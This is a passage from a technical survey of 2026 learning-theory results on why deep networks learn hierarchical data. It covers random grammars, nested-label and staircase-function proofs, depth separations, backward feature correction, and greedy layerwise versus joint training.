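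The conditions are informal, and their meaning depends on the task. Ren and colleagues offer them as sufficient, not necessary. They also apply the principle to certain deep quadratic functions of ±1 inputs, where uncorrelated terms provide the clean signal.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof and the experiments cover different learners. In the proof, the network is given the branching factor s, each layer trains separately, and the random non-linear maps stay fixed. Each stage is therefore an ordinary least-squares problem, which gradient descent can solve easily. In the experiments, all the layers trained together, and the fully connected networks had no information about s. The experiments suggest that neither separate training nor knowledge of s is essential, but the theorem assumes both. As of June 2026, Ren and colleagues listed the case of an unknown tree as an open question,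 along with how to include corrections from higher layers to lower ones.

The missing lower bound for shallow networks matters more to the claim that depth reduces the number of examples needed. The theorem shows that a deep network can learn from far fewer examples than the total, but without a lower bound, a better shallow method might do the same. Lazy networks did use the correlations between single patches and the label, so a useful bound would have to show that shallow learners cannot reach a low error from those correlations.

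Learning from tree-structured data does not always require a deep network. Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, study a binary tree whose root is +1 or −1. Each child copies its parent's value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes the opposite value, and the task is to infer the root from the leaves. The best method works up the tree level by level, but a simple majority vote among the leaves is almost as accurate because every leaf is a noisy copy of the root. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the symbol "a" can help to represent P, Q or R, depending on its position and its neighbour, so a vote among single symbols cannot determine the label. The advantage of depth must therefore come from how the symbols combine.

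Natural data are also much less regular than these grammars. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every symbol expands into the same number of symbols, every input has the same tree shape, all of a symbol's rules are equally common, and every patch has only one possible source. In natural data, words can be ambiguous, phrases vary in length, and an object can appear almost anywhere in a photograph. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding errors to the rules and making some rules more common than others, which might produce several characteristic sample sizes instead of one. Later work has adapted the model to language, as in Cagnetta and Wyart's *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

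Cagnetta and colleagues also use their formula, n_c m^L, to estimate roughly how many examples a network needs to learn CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 rules per symbol, the formula gives between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. But they assumed reasonable numbers of levels and rules instead of measuring them in the photographs. The range also spans a factor of 27, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs resemble the model.

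## Proofs for networks whose depth grows with the task

The theorem about random grammars covers any number of levels, but it leaves open whether a shallow network could learn the same data. Two more results from 2026 concern targets with many levels. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Amit Daniely proves that residual networks can learn extremely deep targets if every training example includes the answers to all intermediate steps. Ren, Wang and Lee give the learner only one number per example, and also prove that a broad class of shallow networks cannot represent the target.

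A small example applies to both results. Eight inputs x_1, …, x_8, each +1 or −1, form seven products: the pairs x_1x_2, x_3x_4, x_5x_6 and x_7x_8, the products of four x_1x_2x_3x_4 and x_5x_6x_7x_8, and the product of all eight. Each longer product multiplies two from the level below. If the training examples revealed only the longest product, the learner would have to learn a parity, which gradient descent fails to do when there are many inputs. The two results differ in how the training examples reveal the other six products.

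### Labels that depend on simpler labels

In Daniely's setting, each example has n yes-or-no labels, written as +1 or −1. A photograph might have labels for "curved line", "wheel", "window" and "car". Some labels are simple functions of the input, and the rest are simple functions of simpler labels.

"Simple" here means a polynomial threshold function. A label f is a (K, M) polynomial threshold function if some polynomial p of degree at most K satisfies p(x)f(x) ≥ 1 for every input x, and the squares of its coefficients add up to at most M². The sign of p then gives the label, and p is always at least 1 away from zero. Suppose "car" is true exactly when "wheel" (u) and "window" (v) are both true. The polynomial u + v − 1 equals 1 when both are true and −1 or −3 otherwise, so K = 1 and M = √3 suffice. Any function of only K labels is a (K, 1) polynomial threshold function.

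An (r, K, M) hierarchy is a nested sequence of label sets L_1 ⊆ L_2 ⊆ … ⊆ L_r, the last of which contains all n labels. Each label in L_1 is a (K, M) polynomial threshold function of the input, and each label in a later set L_i is a (K, M) polynomial threshold function of the labels in L_(i−1). The seven products, taken as labels, form a (3, 2, 1) hierarchy in which L_1 contains the four products of two, L_2 adds the two products of four, and L_3 adds the product of eight.

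Daniely proves that for any constant K, layerwise training of a residual network learns every target with such a hierarchy. The number of examples, the size of the network and the running time are polynomial in n, M, the number of inputs d and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted probability of getting any label wrong. The designer must know r, K and M, but not which labels belong to which level. The inputs may follow any distribution, an advantage over theorems that require Gaussian or uniformly random inputs. An extended version for images and text has separate labels at every position, each depending on simpler labels nearby.

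### How the layers learn the labels

Each layer after the first maps its input h to h + W_2σ(W_1h + b), where W_1 and b are random and stay fixed. W_2 starts at zero, so an untrained layer passes its input on unchanged. Training adjusts only W_2, one layer at a time from the bottom up. Each stage is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The proof follows the labels up the hierarchy:

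1. The first layer learns the labels in L_1. If the layer is wide enough, a weighted sum of its random units can approximate any of the required low-degree polynomials.
2. The predictions now have the right signs but may be too small, such as 0.2 where the label is 1. The polynomials for L_2 might not work with such values, so the next layers sharpen the predictions. Daniely compares each layer with the map z → 1.5z − 0.5z³, which moves 0.2 to 0.296 and, after six applications, to 0.995. A layer can approximate this map, and training finds a correction that reduces the error at least about as much.
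3. When the predictions for L_1 are close enough to +1 and −1, the labels in L_2 are low-degree threshold functions of the predictions themselves. The next layer learns them, and the cycle repeats.

The loss function is unusual in that it is infinite if any training prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in absolute value. Predictions for labels that are still too difficult can stay at zero until the network has learned the labels they depend on.

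The resulting bounds are very loose. If each label depends on two simpler ones and there are a million examples, the theorem requires about 4,600 layers for each level of the hierarchy. Its bound on the number of examples contains a factor of 256⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, so it requires far more than a million examples.

### Why the targets can be so deep

A logic circuit becomes a hierarchy if every gate's output is a label, because each gate is a function of a few earlier gates. A chain of a thousand gates gives a thousand levels. The theorem therefore covers circuits whose depth is polynomial in the number of inputs. According to Daniely, circuits of logarithmic depth can compute all the targets in earlier theorems about training. A standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that some polynomial-size circuits cannot be converted to logarithmic depth, so computing their outputs would take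 more layers.

Some of these circuits compute cryptographic functions. Daniely acknowledges that learning such a function from its final output alone is probably intractable. When the labels also include the output of every gate, learning it becomes a series of easy problems. The theorem therefore depends heavily on the extra labels to reach the depth it does.

### Whether people supply the hierarchy

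Daniely argues that such labels are available in practice. Programmers first tried to make computers recognise cars by writing out the brain's procedure by hand, and they failed because people cannot describe that procedure in full. But people can say whether a picture contains wheels, windows or dark areas. Daniely regards these answers as fragments of the procedure, and the internet as an enormous collection of such fragments, from very simple to very complex.

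A theorem formalizes part of this argument. It models the brain as a circuit with r layers of d units, each +1 or −1, in which every unit depends on K units of the layer below. Each label the teacher provides is a majority vote among k randomly chosen units of one layer, where k is odd and each unit's vote may be reversed at random. If the number of labels per layer is somewhat larger than k²d log|X|, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, then with high probability the labels form an (r, K, M) hierarchy with M on the order of kd^K.

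The proof recovers the hidden units from the votes. In a vote among three units, the result agrees with any one of them (after any reversal) with probability 3/4, so averaging over many votes that include a given unit reveals its value. The recovered units determine the next layer of the circuit, and therefore that layer's votes. The averaging is linear, so the polynomial that predicts those votes still has degree at most K.

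With 1,000 units per layer, votes among three units and a million possible inputs, the formula gives about 124,000 labels per layer, or more than a hundred per unit, ignoring constants and smaller factors. Together the labels reveal the state of the entire circuit in scrambled form, although Daniely describes the teacher as only partially aware of the procedure. The votes are also random and independent, and it is hard to see why the categories people use would resemble them.

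The main objection is that each example must carry all its positive labels, so the network is given the intermediate answers and does not have to discover them. Ren and colleagues describe the theorem this way in their paper on random grammars. They add that access to intermediate results makes the clean signal, one of their own conditions for layerwise learning, hold almost trivially. Daniely calls the assumption "extremely strong supervision" and notes that a picture labelled "dog" usually lacks the label "animal". Other algorithms can learn these hierarchies from one positive label per example, but whether gradient training of a network can do so remains open.

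The network does learn how the labels depend on one another, since the training data doesn't indicate which labels are simple or which help to predict "car". This could be relevant to a model that learns very many tasks at once. But the theorem does not address the usual account, in which a network develops a wheel detector because it is trained to recognise cars. It also does not cover labels scattered over different examples, as they are on the internet. Daniely proposes testing whether real data, with enough labels, has a hierarchical structure, but the paper contains no such test.

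### One number in place of seven labels

Ren, Wang and Lee combine the seven products into a single target, which they call a deep quadratic function:

f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8) + (1/√2)(x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8) + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8 ].

The inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the squared norm of f, which is the average of f², equals the sum of the squared coefficients. The four pairs contribute 4 × 1/12, the two products of four contribute 2 × 1/6, and the last product contributes 1/3, so each level contributes a third of the total. The learner receives x and f(x), but not the separate products.

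It is also not given the way the inputs pair up. There are 105 ways to divide eight inputs into pairs and three ways to pair the results, which makes 315 possible targets. In general, d is a power of two, and there are log_2 d levels, each with an equal share of the squared norm.

Deep quadratic functions belong to a larger class, the hierarchical staircase functions. The test for membership starts with a collection containing the constant 1 and the single inputs. Each round adds every product in the target's Fourier spectrum that equals a product of at most D items already collected, where repeated inputs cancel because x_i² = 1. The target belongs to the class with local degree D if repeated rounds collect its whole spectrum. The degree can double in each round, whereas each step of an ordinary staircase adds one input.

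The limit on D is important. Suppose the target contains each input as a separate term, and also the product of an unknown half of the inputs. This target is a merged staircase because the product adds no new input. But the separate terms give no information about which half is in the product, so finding the product is as hard as learning a parity of d/2 inputs.

### Following the learner through its layers

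Each layer receives the original inputs and the products that the previous layer kept. It forms all products of at most D of these, which serve as candidate features, and fits a weighted sum of the candidates to the target. For eight inputs and D = 2, training proceeds as follows:

1. The first layer has 37 candidates: the constant, the eight inputs and their 28 pairs. It keeps the four pairs that occur in the target.
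2. The second layer receives the eight inputs and the four pairs, which give 79 candidates. Ten of them match a product in the target, because each pair occurs twice, once as a stored feature and once as a new product of two inputs. The layer keeps one copy of each pair and the two products of four.
3. The third layer has 106 candidates, including the product of the two products of four. It keeps all seven products.

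The theorem allows for a fourth layer, which only has to fit the seven coefficients again.

The selection uses coordinate descent. All of a layer's weights start at zero, and training adjusts them one at a time, each time minimising the squared error on a fresh set of examples. Because different products are uncorrelated, the best weight for a candidate depends only on how much of that product is still missing from the fit. If the target does not contain the product, the weight differs from zero only by sampling error, and the algorithm sets it to exactly zero. The same happens to a duplicate if an earlier copy has already accounted for the product. If duplicates were kept, they would produce more duplicates in later layers and soon fill the available space.

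With 1,024 inputs there are 2^1024 possible products, but the learner tests only about 2.1 million candidates at each layer. Ren, Wang and Lee prove that the network size, the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d, the number of layers, the number of products in the target and 1/κ, where κ is the size of the smallest nonzero coefficient.

For deep quadratic functions, the bound on the number of examples grows roughly as d¹⁰, apart from logarithmic factors. With eight input variables, it exceeds 40 billion per layer before constants and logarithmic factors are included, although there are only 256 possible inputs. Like the bounds for nested labels, it shows that the number of examples needed grows polynomially, but it does not predict how many training would need.

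Unlike in Daniely's theorem, the learner has to discover the intermediate products, but the argument still requires products from every level to appear in the target f(x) with detectable coefficients. With 1,024 inputs, the smallest coefficient is about 0.014, which is small but detectable. If the target contained only the product of all the inputs, training the first layer would not identify any products to keep.

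### Why a fixed number of layers is not enough

The second half of the result is a lower bound on error. For any fixed number of layers and large enough d, every network of polynomial width that meets certain conditions has an L² error (the square root of the mean squared error) of at least 1/4 on every deep quadratic function. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. The bound limits what these networks can represent, so no training method or amount of data could bring the error below 1/4.

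The proof replaces the network with a polynomial. On a limited interval, a polynomial of moderate degree can approximate a smooth function such as tanh very closely. If a polynomial of degree 10 replaced the activation function in every layer, the network's output would have degree at most 10 with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 1,000 with three. For any fixed number of layers, the degree is far below √d when d is large. With log_2 d layers, it could reach about d^3.3, which is more than the degree d needed for the product of all d inputs.

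A polynomial of degree below √d is uncorrelated with every product of √d or more inputs. Those products account for at least a third of the target's squared norm, so the polynomial's L² error is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. The network's error is nearly the same, which is well above the stated 1/4.

The approximation could still fail if a unit's input fell outside the interval, where the polynomial may become enormous. The limit on the weights makes this rare by ensuring that changing one input has little effect on the network. Ren, Wang and Lee choose the intervals from the last layer back to the first, using wider intervals for earlier layers, so that the rare failures add almost nothing to the average error.

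The lower bound rests on four assumptions:

- The inputs are independent and uniform. This makes the products uncorrelated, so a low-degree polynomial cannot imitate a high-degree one.
- The number of layers is fixed and the width is polynomial in d. The bound on the degree grows so quickly with the number of layers that it excludes nothing at logarithmic depth.
- The activation functions are smooth, which allows accurate approximation by polynomials of low degree. Tanh, the sigmoid, softplus and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero.
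- The weights are bounded, so that no layer can stretch a vector by more than a limited factor. The factor may grow with d, but with two hidden layers it must grow more slowly than d^(1/4096).

The result would be false without the limit on the weights, because a single cosine unit can compute the product of any number of inputs. For all eight inputs, the unit computes cos(4π − (π/2)(x_1 + … + x_8)), whose argument is π times the number of inputs equal to −1. The cosine is therefore 1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd, which is the product of the inputs. One hidden layer of seven such units can represent f, and one of d − 1 units can represent the general version. The weight vector for the longest product has length (π/2)√d, which exceeds the limit once d is large.

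ReLU networks avoid the bound too. One hidden layer of about d ReLUs can compute a parity of d inputs, so about d log_2 d units are enough for all the products in a deep quadratic function. The separation therefore applies to shallow networks with smooth activations and small weights, and does not mean that shallow networks in general need exponentially many units. In *Every Layer Counts*, by contrast, Safran proved that networks one layer too shallow need exponential width to approximate certain targets, whatever their weights. The paper does not show that training can find the deep solution.

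The "large enough d" in the theorem is also very large. Even with all constants set to 1, the proof for two hidden layers bounds the polynomial's degree by (log d)⁶⁰, which is smaller than √d only when d exceeds about 10³⁴⁸. A gap may well appear at ordinary sizes, but the theorem does not establish one there.

The network that learns the target has layers that multiply features and select among them, so it is of a different type from the networks in the lower bound. Ren, Wang and Lee therefore convert the trained network into an ordinary one with cosine units and log_2 d + 3 layers. No layer of the converted network stretches a vector by more than a factor of five, whatever the value of d. This network meets every condition of the lower bound except the fixed number of layers, so the comparison of what the networks can represent is fair.

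Together, the learning guarantee and the lower bound give the first algorithmic separation between networks of constant and logarithmic depth. Earlier separations mostly compared two layers with three. The learning guarantee covers more targets than the lower bound does. For example, an addressing function, which uses k of its inputs to select one of 2^k others, is a hierarchical staircase function with local degree 2. But its products contain at most k + 1 inputs, roughly log_2 d, so the lower bound's argument, which requires high degree, does not apply to it.

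### How the two results compare

| | Nested labels | Hierarchical staircase functions |
|---|---|---|
| What each example shows | The input and all n labels | The input and one number |
| Distribution of inputs | Any | Independent and uniform, ±1 |
| Depth of the target | Up to polynomial in d | log_2 d levels for deep quadratic functions |
| Architecture | Residual layers with random inner weights | Layers that multiply up to D features and select among the results |
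| Training | One layer at a time, all labels together | One layer at a time, one weight at a time |
| Are constant-depth networks ruled out? | No | Yes, with smooth activations and bounded weights |

Daniely thus reaches much deeper targets under weaker assumptions about the inputs, while Ren, Wang and Lee provide much better evidence that depth is useful. In both cases, the label gives more than the final answer, unlike the label "car" on a photograph. Random grammars are closer to the photograph case, because each example has only a single class label.

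Both proofs also rely on training one layer at a time. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) proves a guarantee for training all layers at once on another hierarchical target, but only for a fixed number of layers. Ren, Wang and Lee list end-to-end training and more standard architectures among the next steps for their separation result.

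## Training the layers together instead of one at a time

Most of the proofs described so far assume that each layer is trained and then frozen before the next one starts. In practice all the layers train at once, so the features of a lower layer keep changing while the layers above it learn. The proofs could still describe practice well if the layers learn roughly one after another even when trained together. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) argues that end-to-end training does implicitly proceed this way. But joint training might also find features that a lower layer could not find without the influence of the layers above it. The layerwise theorems would then leave out part of the mechanism, and so would the usual account, in which learning edges helps the network learn wheels but not the reverse.

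### How a higher layer can correct a lower one

Allen-Zhu and Li call such help backward feature correction. Each level of their targets squares weighted sums of features from the levels below, which doubles the degree. The target is a weighted sum of the outputs of all levels, and the weight α shrinks quickly from each level to the next.

A cut-down version of their own example has two levels:

f(x) = x_1⁴ + α(x_1⁴ + x_3)², with α = 0.01.

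The lower layer can represent the first term. The second term has degree eight and needs an upper layer that receives x_1⁴ and x_3.

If the lower layer trains alone, it looks for the polynomial of degree four that best fits the whole target. Part of the second term resembles such a polynomial, so the lower layer absorbs it. For a suitable distribution of inputs, it learns (x_1² + 0.01x_3²)² instead of x_1⁴. Joint training can then repair the feature, as the values at x_1 = x_3 = 1 illustrate:

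1. The lower layer's feature equals 1.0201 instead of 1. The upper layer contributes nothing yet, so the whole second term, 0.01 × (1 + 1)² = 0.04, still distorts what the lower layer learns.
2. The upper layer learns the second term from the faulty feature. Its output is 0.01 × (1.0201 + 1)², or about 0.0408, which leaves a distortion of only 0.0008.
3. The lower layer continues to train and now has much less to absorb. Its feature moves to about (x_1² + 0.0001x_3²)², which equals 1.0002.
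4. The upper layer's error falls to 0.000008, and the cycle continues.

Freezing the lower layer after the first step would have made the repair impossible. Random grammars don't have this problem because they meet the clean-signal condition, under which a lower layer gains nothing by computing what the higher layers should.

For targets with more levels, Allen-Zhu and Li bound the squared error of a level's features by roughly the square of the ratio between the first untrained level's weight and the level's own weight. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound for the lowest features is about 0.01 when they train alone and 0.0001 once the second level trains with them. The bound applies to the networks that training reaches, but other networks might predict equally well with quite different features.

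A lower layer can also fit its part of the target perfectly and still learn the wrong features. Suppose that part is x_1⁴ + x_2⁴, and the upper layer needs the two terms separately. The lower layer could instead learn (x_1² + 2x_2²)²/5 and (2x_1² − x_2²)²/5, which have the same sum, but the upper layer cannot build what it needs from them with one more quadratic function. Allen-Zhu and Li solve this by giving the lower layer more units than the sum requires. Each unit learns a different random mixture of x_1² and x_2², and together the units contain enough information for the next layer.

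### What the theorem assumes

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns these targets to any desired accuracy. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the input dimension d and the inverse of the error, and the number of levels may grow with d. Kernel methods need more than polynomial resources to learn the same targets, and so do two-layer networks with polynomial activation functions of degree up to 2^L, where L is the number of layers in the deep network.

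However, L must grow more slowly than log log d, which is only about 2.6 for a million inputs. The theorem therefore concerns a limit that no real network comes near, and it says little about a network with 34 layers. It also makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian or come from certain mixtures of Gaussians.
- Each level has far fewer features than there are inputs, and the permitted number shrinks from level to level.
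- Each level contributes much less to the target than the level below. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap.
- Some connections skip a level. The proof uses them to pin down the features.

Allen-Zhu and Li offer measurements on CIFAR-10 as evidence of the information gap. A network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75 per cent of the images correctly, while going from depth 7 to depth 8 adds less than one percentage point. But diminishing returns from extra layers don't show that the labels have the additive form that the theorem requires. In earlier experiments that they cite, networks failed to learn hierarchically without the gap, even when a hierarchical network had generated the labels.

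The training procedure is closer to practice than freezing the lower layers, though still specialised. A new layer joins the training whenever the error falls below a set threshold, and the lower layers continue to learn. The units square their inputs. Each layer has a wide set of weights and a compressed copy initialised by a matrix decomposition, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. The designer has to search over the level weights and the pattern of connections.

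In their conference abstract, Allen-Zhu and Li say that they know of no layerwise algorithm that learns these targets efficiently. Their theorem does not prove that layerwise training fails, however, and their lower bounds cover only non-hierarchical learners.

### Freezing the layers of an image classifier

The same paper tests the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first few layers of a 34-layer residual network without the rest, froze some of them, and then trained all the layers above the frozen ones. They got the following results when they trained nine layers first.

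| Layers frozen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 69.8% |
| 1 to 7 | 72.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 76.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 only | 79.9% |
| None | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, even though the nine had been trained together. Most of that drop disappeared when the upper six could adapt to the layers above. In stricter experiments that trained each layer separately and then froze it, accuracy in moderately wide networks stopped improving after about three layers.

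Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the lower layers need only a small correction, because their weights before and after joint training had a correlation of 0.965. In the run with no frozen layers, however, a penalty kept those weights close to their earlier values. The result shows that a small correction is enough for good accuracy, but not how far ordinary training would have moved the weights.

Another possible explanation for the accuracies is that layers that first had to support a classifier on their own discarded information that later layers could have used. Joint training would fix that too, even if the lower layers hadn't learned any complicated part of the target. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment would have to identify what changed in the features as well as measure the final accuracy.

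### How far greedy training can go

The case for joint training looked weaker after Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained competitive networks one layer at a time on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs (*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, 2018). They trained each new layer together with a small auxiliary classifier, then froze the layer and discarded the classifier. VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 67.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes when trained this way, compared with 67.9 per cent when trained end to end.

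For that result, most of the layers were each trained together with two extra hidden layers in an auxiliary classifier. Because those extra layers can correct the one below them, Allen-Zhu and Li do not count the method as layerwise. On this reading, the experiment supports backward correction and suggests that the correction need not reach far down the network.

That reply does not cover the simplest version, whose auxiliary classifier only averages its inputs and takes weighted sums. An eight-layer network trained this way reached 58.1 per cent accuracy, slightly above AlexNet's 56.5 per cent. Its accuracy rose almost linearly over the first five layers instead of stalling at the third. Auxiliary classifiers with one and two hidden layers raised the final accuracy to 65.7 and 69.7 per cent. Those networks also differed in width and normalisation, and the last auxiliary classifier became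 part of the finished network, so feedback from higher layers may not explain the whole improvement.

Belilovsky and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could separate the classes at each layer. With the simplest auxiliary classifier, separability rose fastest at first but levelled off lower than with deeper auxiliary classifiers. Making each layer as useful as possible straight away therefore did not best prepare the layers above.

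The simplest version used layers at least 256 channels wide, where a channel is one learned pattern detector applied across the image. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, studied the effect of width directly. They trained four- and eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 images without labels, by rewarding similar representations for two altered versions of the same image. They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier to measure how well the representations separated the classes.

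Widening the four-layer network 32-fold raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points with greedy training and 8.0 with joint training. At that width, greedy training finished ahead in all three runs. Part of the reversal came from a decline late in joint training. In one run, its accuracy peaked at 77.4 per cent and ended at 75.4, while greedy training stayed near 78.3. Joint training still reached the lower loss on the task it was optimising, so greedy training was ahead only in the separate classification test. In the eight-layer network, the two methods finished nearly level at 16 times the original width, but joint training had the higher peak. Wide layers may retain more information for later layers, which would reduce the need for correction from those layers.

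The gap is more persistent in language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided models with 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks of layers. They trained all the blocks at the same time, each with its own auxiliary predictor, but passed no gradient from one block to the one below. The table gives the increase in loss over joint training, in nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word).

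| Model | Blocks | Simplest auxiliary predictor | Best auxiliary predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| 125 million | 4 | 0.132 | 0.074 |
| 400 million | 2 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
| 400 million | 4 | 0.112 | 0.062 |

Under joint training, the larger model, trained on correspondingly more text, had a loss 0.353 lower than the smaller model's. The gaps are between 5 and 37 per cent of that improvement. They more than doubled when the number of blocks increased from two to four, and they remained even though the auxiliary predictors gave the divided models extra computation. Each block contained at least three layers, so these figures do not show how much the loss would rise if every layer were trained separately.

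In the four-block models, the first block alone predicted the next token almost as well as the whole stack, which Moon and colleagues call representation myopia. Training the first block to also predict the token after next reduced the gap, but making the same change to all the auxiliary predictors widened it. Some of the gap therefore came from what the first block was trained to predict, and a better local objective could reduce it without any gradient from later blocks. Moon and colleagues mention backward feature correction and lost information as possible causes, but their measurements don't separate the two.

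### Features that only the upper layers can reveal

Backward feature correction improves a feature that the lower layer has already roughly learned. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger effect, in which a lower-layer feature is undetectable until a higher layer has learned something. The paper extends Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi), a theory that replaces gradient descent with a calculation selecting each layer's features in turn.

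Training the layers together couples a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing weights. The gradient for the incoming weights depends on how strongly the unit affects the final output, which depends on its outgoing weights and the layers above. When those layers are untrained, this effect is nearly the same for every example, so the unit can only learn features that are informative about the label. Once those layers have learned something, the effect varies between examples, and the label is effectively multiplied by a signal from the layers above.

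The theory summarises this in a matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers. Let z_j be a feature that the lower layer receives, and g_i the sensitivity of the network's output to the input of unit i in the upper layer. Entry (i, j) of the matrix is the average of y·g_i·z_j over the examples, where y is the label. The matrix's leading singular vectors give a lower feature χ and an upper response ψ for which the average of yψχ is as large as possible, subject to limits on their size. In the original theory, one instead looks for a single feature φ whose square correlates with the label.

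The predicted features therefore change, because neither member of the pair has to be informative alone. In Dandi and colleagues' example, a detector for fur texture could become useful together with an upper-layer response to eyes or ears, if the combination is more informative about the label than either part.

A small example shows how a feature can be hidden. Let y = Q + ZS, where Q, Z and S are independent with mean zero, and S is +1 or −1. The average of yS equals the average of Z, which is zero, so S looks irrelevant. But the average of yZS equals the average of Z², which is positive. A network that has learned Z in a higher layer can use it to detect S.

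Dandi and colleagues build a deeper version, which they call the deep staircase. Q and Z are quadratic functions of visible features, S depends on two hidden groups of features in the same lower level, and the label passes through a tanh. All the lower-level features are quadratic in the input. The label-weighted averages in the original theory contain no information about the hidden groups, even after the label is transformed. Reusing examples helps some two-layer networks, but it would therefore not help that method detect these groups.

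In simulations, gradient descent on all the layers together found the hidden features, as did the new spectral algorithm, BackLoFi, which runs the original calculation from bottom to top and then revises the layers from top to bottom. The layerwise versions of both methods found only the visible features. Ignoring constants, the theory predicts that with 100 inputs and ten features in each group, the visible features appear at around 100,000 examples and the hidden ones at around a million. The second figure relies on a partly heuristic estimate of how quickly the upper response becomes informative.

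This is the clearest case so far of a hierarchical target on which the choice between layerwise and joint training matters. But the separation applies only to a particular family of layerwise statistics. Since Z is a quadratic function of the visible features, a first layer that searched degree-eight polynomials in the input could in principle detect the hidden groups, though this would probably take an enormous amount of computation.

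Dandi and colleagues also tested BackLoFi on CIFAR-10, with the labels reduced to animal or vehicle. It was more accurate than the original calculation at every training-set size, with both fully connected and convolutional networks. The convolutional version trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of the accuracy that the original calculation reached with 50,000. With few images it matched or beat gradient descent, but with the largest training sets it closed only about half of the gap between the original calculation and gradient descent.

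These results show that information from the upper layers is useful on real images. They are weaker evidence that gradient descent learns the same pairs of features, because two methods can reach the same accuracy with different features. Choosing both methods' settings by test error also makes the absolute figures optimistic.

### What a proof of ordinary training would need

The theorems about backward coupling still keep much of the network fixed. In one, the predicted pairs provably grow exponentially when a single unit's incoming and outgoing weights train from very small values and all other weights stay frozen. The other covers a complete three-layer network in the limit of infinite width, but the spectral calculation selects the hidden features and only the output layer follows the gradient. Dandi and colleagues list as open problems both repeated corrections outside the first regime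 and guarantees for a finite number of examples.

Bruna's proof for the multiscale single-index model lets all layers change at the same rate, but it maximises a correlation with the label and covers a fixed number of layers. A proof for ordinary training would have to let all layers change at the same rate while also handling a growing number of levels, standard activation functions and the usual loss. It would also have to control a feedback loop in which an inaccurate lower feature gives the upper layer an inaccurate input, and the upper layer then sends an inaccurate signal back down. Allen-Zhu and Li keep this loop stable by assuming that each level is much weaker than the one below. Natural data may not satisfy this assumption, so a more general proof would need another reason why the errors shrink.

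Random grammars are a natural place to start, because layerwise training already works there and experiments suggest that joint training does too. A proof that joint training works would only have to show that the upper layers do no harm by changing while the lower layers learn. Showing that joint training is *necessary* for some target would require a lower bound against layerwise methods in general. The bound would have to specify how wide the layers may be and how large an auxiliary network each may use, since the experiments on ImageNet and on wide networks suggest that whether joint training is necessary could depend heavily on both.

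## Predicting which features are learned from how many examples

A guarantee that training succeeds in polynomial time usually doesn't specify which features a network learns first or how many examples each one needs. Neural LoFi, the layer-by-layer theory that backward coupling extends, addresses both questions and works on real images as well as artificial data. Two other models from 2026 are restricted to artificial data, which makes it possible to prove how many examples the features need.

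### One matrix per layer

Suppose the labels y have an average of zero, with positive values for animals and negative values for vehicles. Let z be the list of features that a layer receives. Neural LoFi builds the next layer as follows:

1. Average y·z over the examples. This gives the direction in which the current features correlate most strongly with the label.
2. Average y·z_i·z_j for every pair of features. The results form a square matrix C, the label-weighted moment matrix.
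3. Keep the direction from step 1 and the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Each eigenvector v defines a new feature φ = v·z, and its eigenvalue is the average of yφ².
4. Pass the kept features through fixed random weights and a non-linear function. The outputs are the features that the next layer receives.

After the last layer, linear or logistic regression fits the labels.

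Step 3 can find features that step 1 misses. Suppose an edge detector responds strongly to vehicles, with half the responses positive and half negative, and stays near zero on animals. Its average response is the same for both classes, so it is not linearly correlated with the label. But its square is much larger for vehicles, which gives it a large negative eigenvalue.

### Where the matrix comes from

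*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* derives the procedure from gradient descent on the squared error, one layer at a time. The initial weights are very small, and those of each layer are much smaller than those of the layer below. For a unit with incoming weights w, one gradient step adds

η × the average of (y − N(x)) · a(x) · σ′(w·z) · z,

where N(x) is the network's output and a(x) measures how strongly the unit affects it. The small weights simplify each factor:

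- The output N(x) is almost zero, so y − N(x) is almost y.
- The later layers respond almost linearly, so a(x) is nearly the same number a for every example.
- The sum w·z is small, so σ′(w·z) is roughly σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·z).

The step is then approximately

ηa · [σ′(0) · (the average of yz) + σ″(0) · Cw].

The first term pushes all units along the same line. The second multiplies the weights by C, and repeated multiplication stretches them most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Since a is random and can have either sign, some units grow along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and others along those with negative ones. Each unit should therefore end up with its own random mixture of the leading eigenvectors. Neural LoFi imitates this by selecting the eigenvectors exactly and then mixing them at random.

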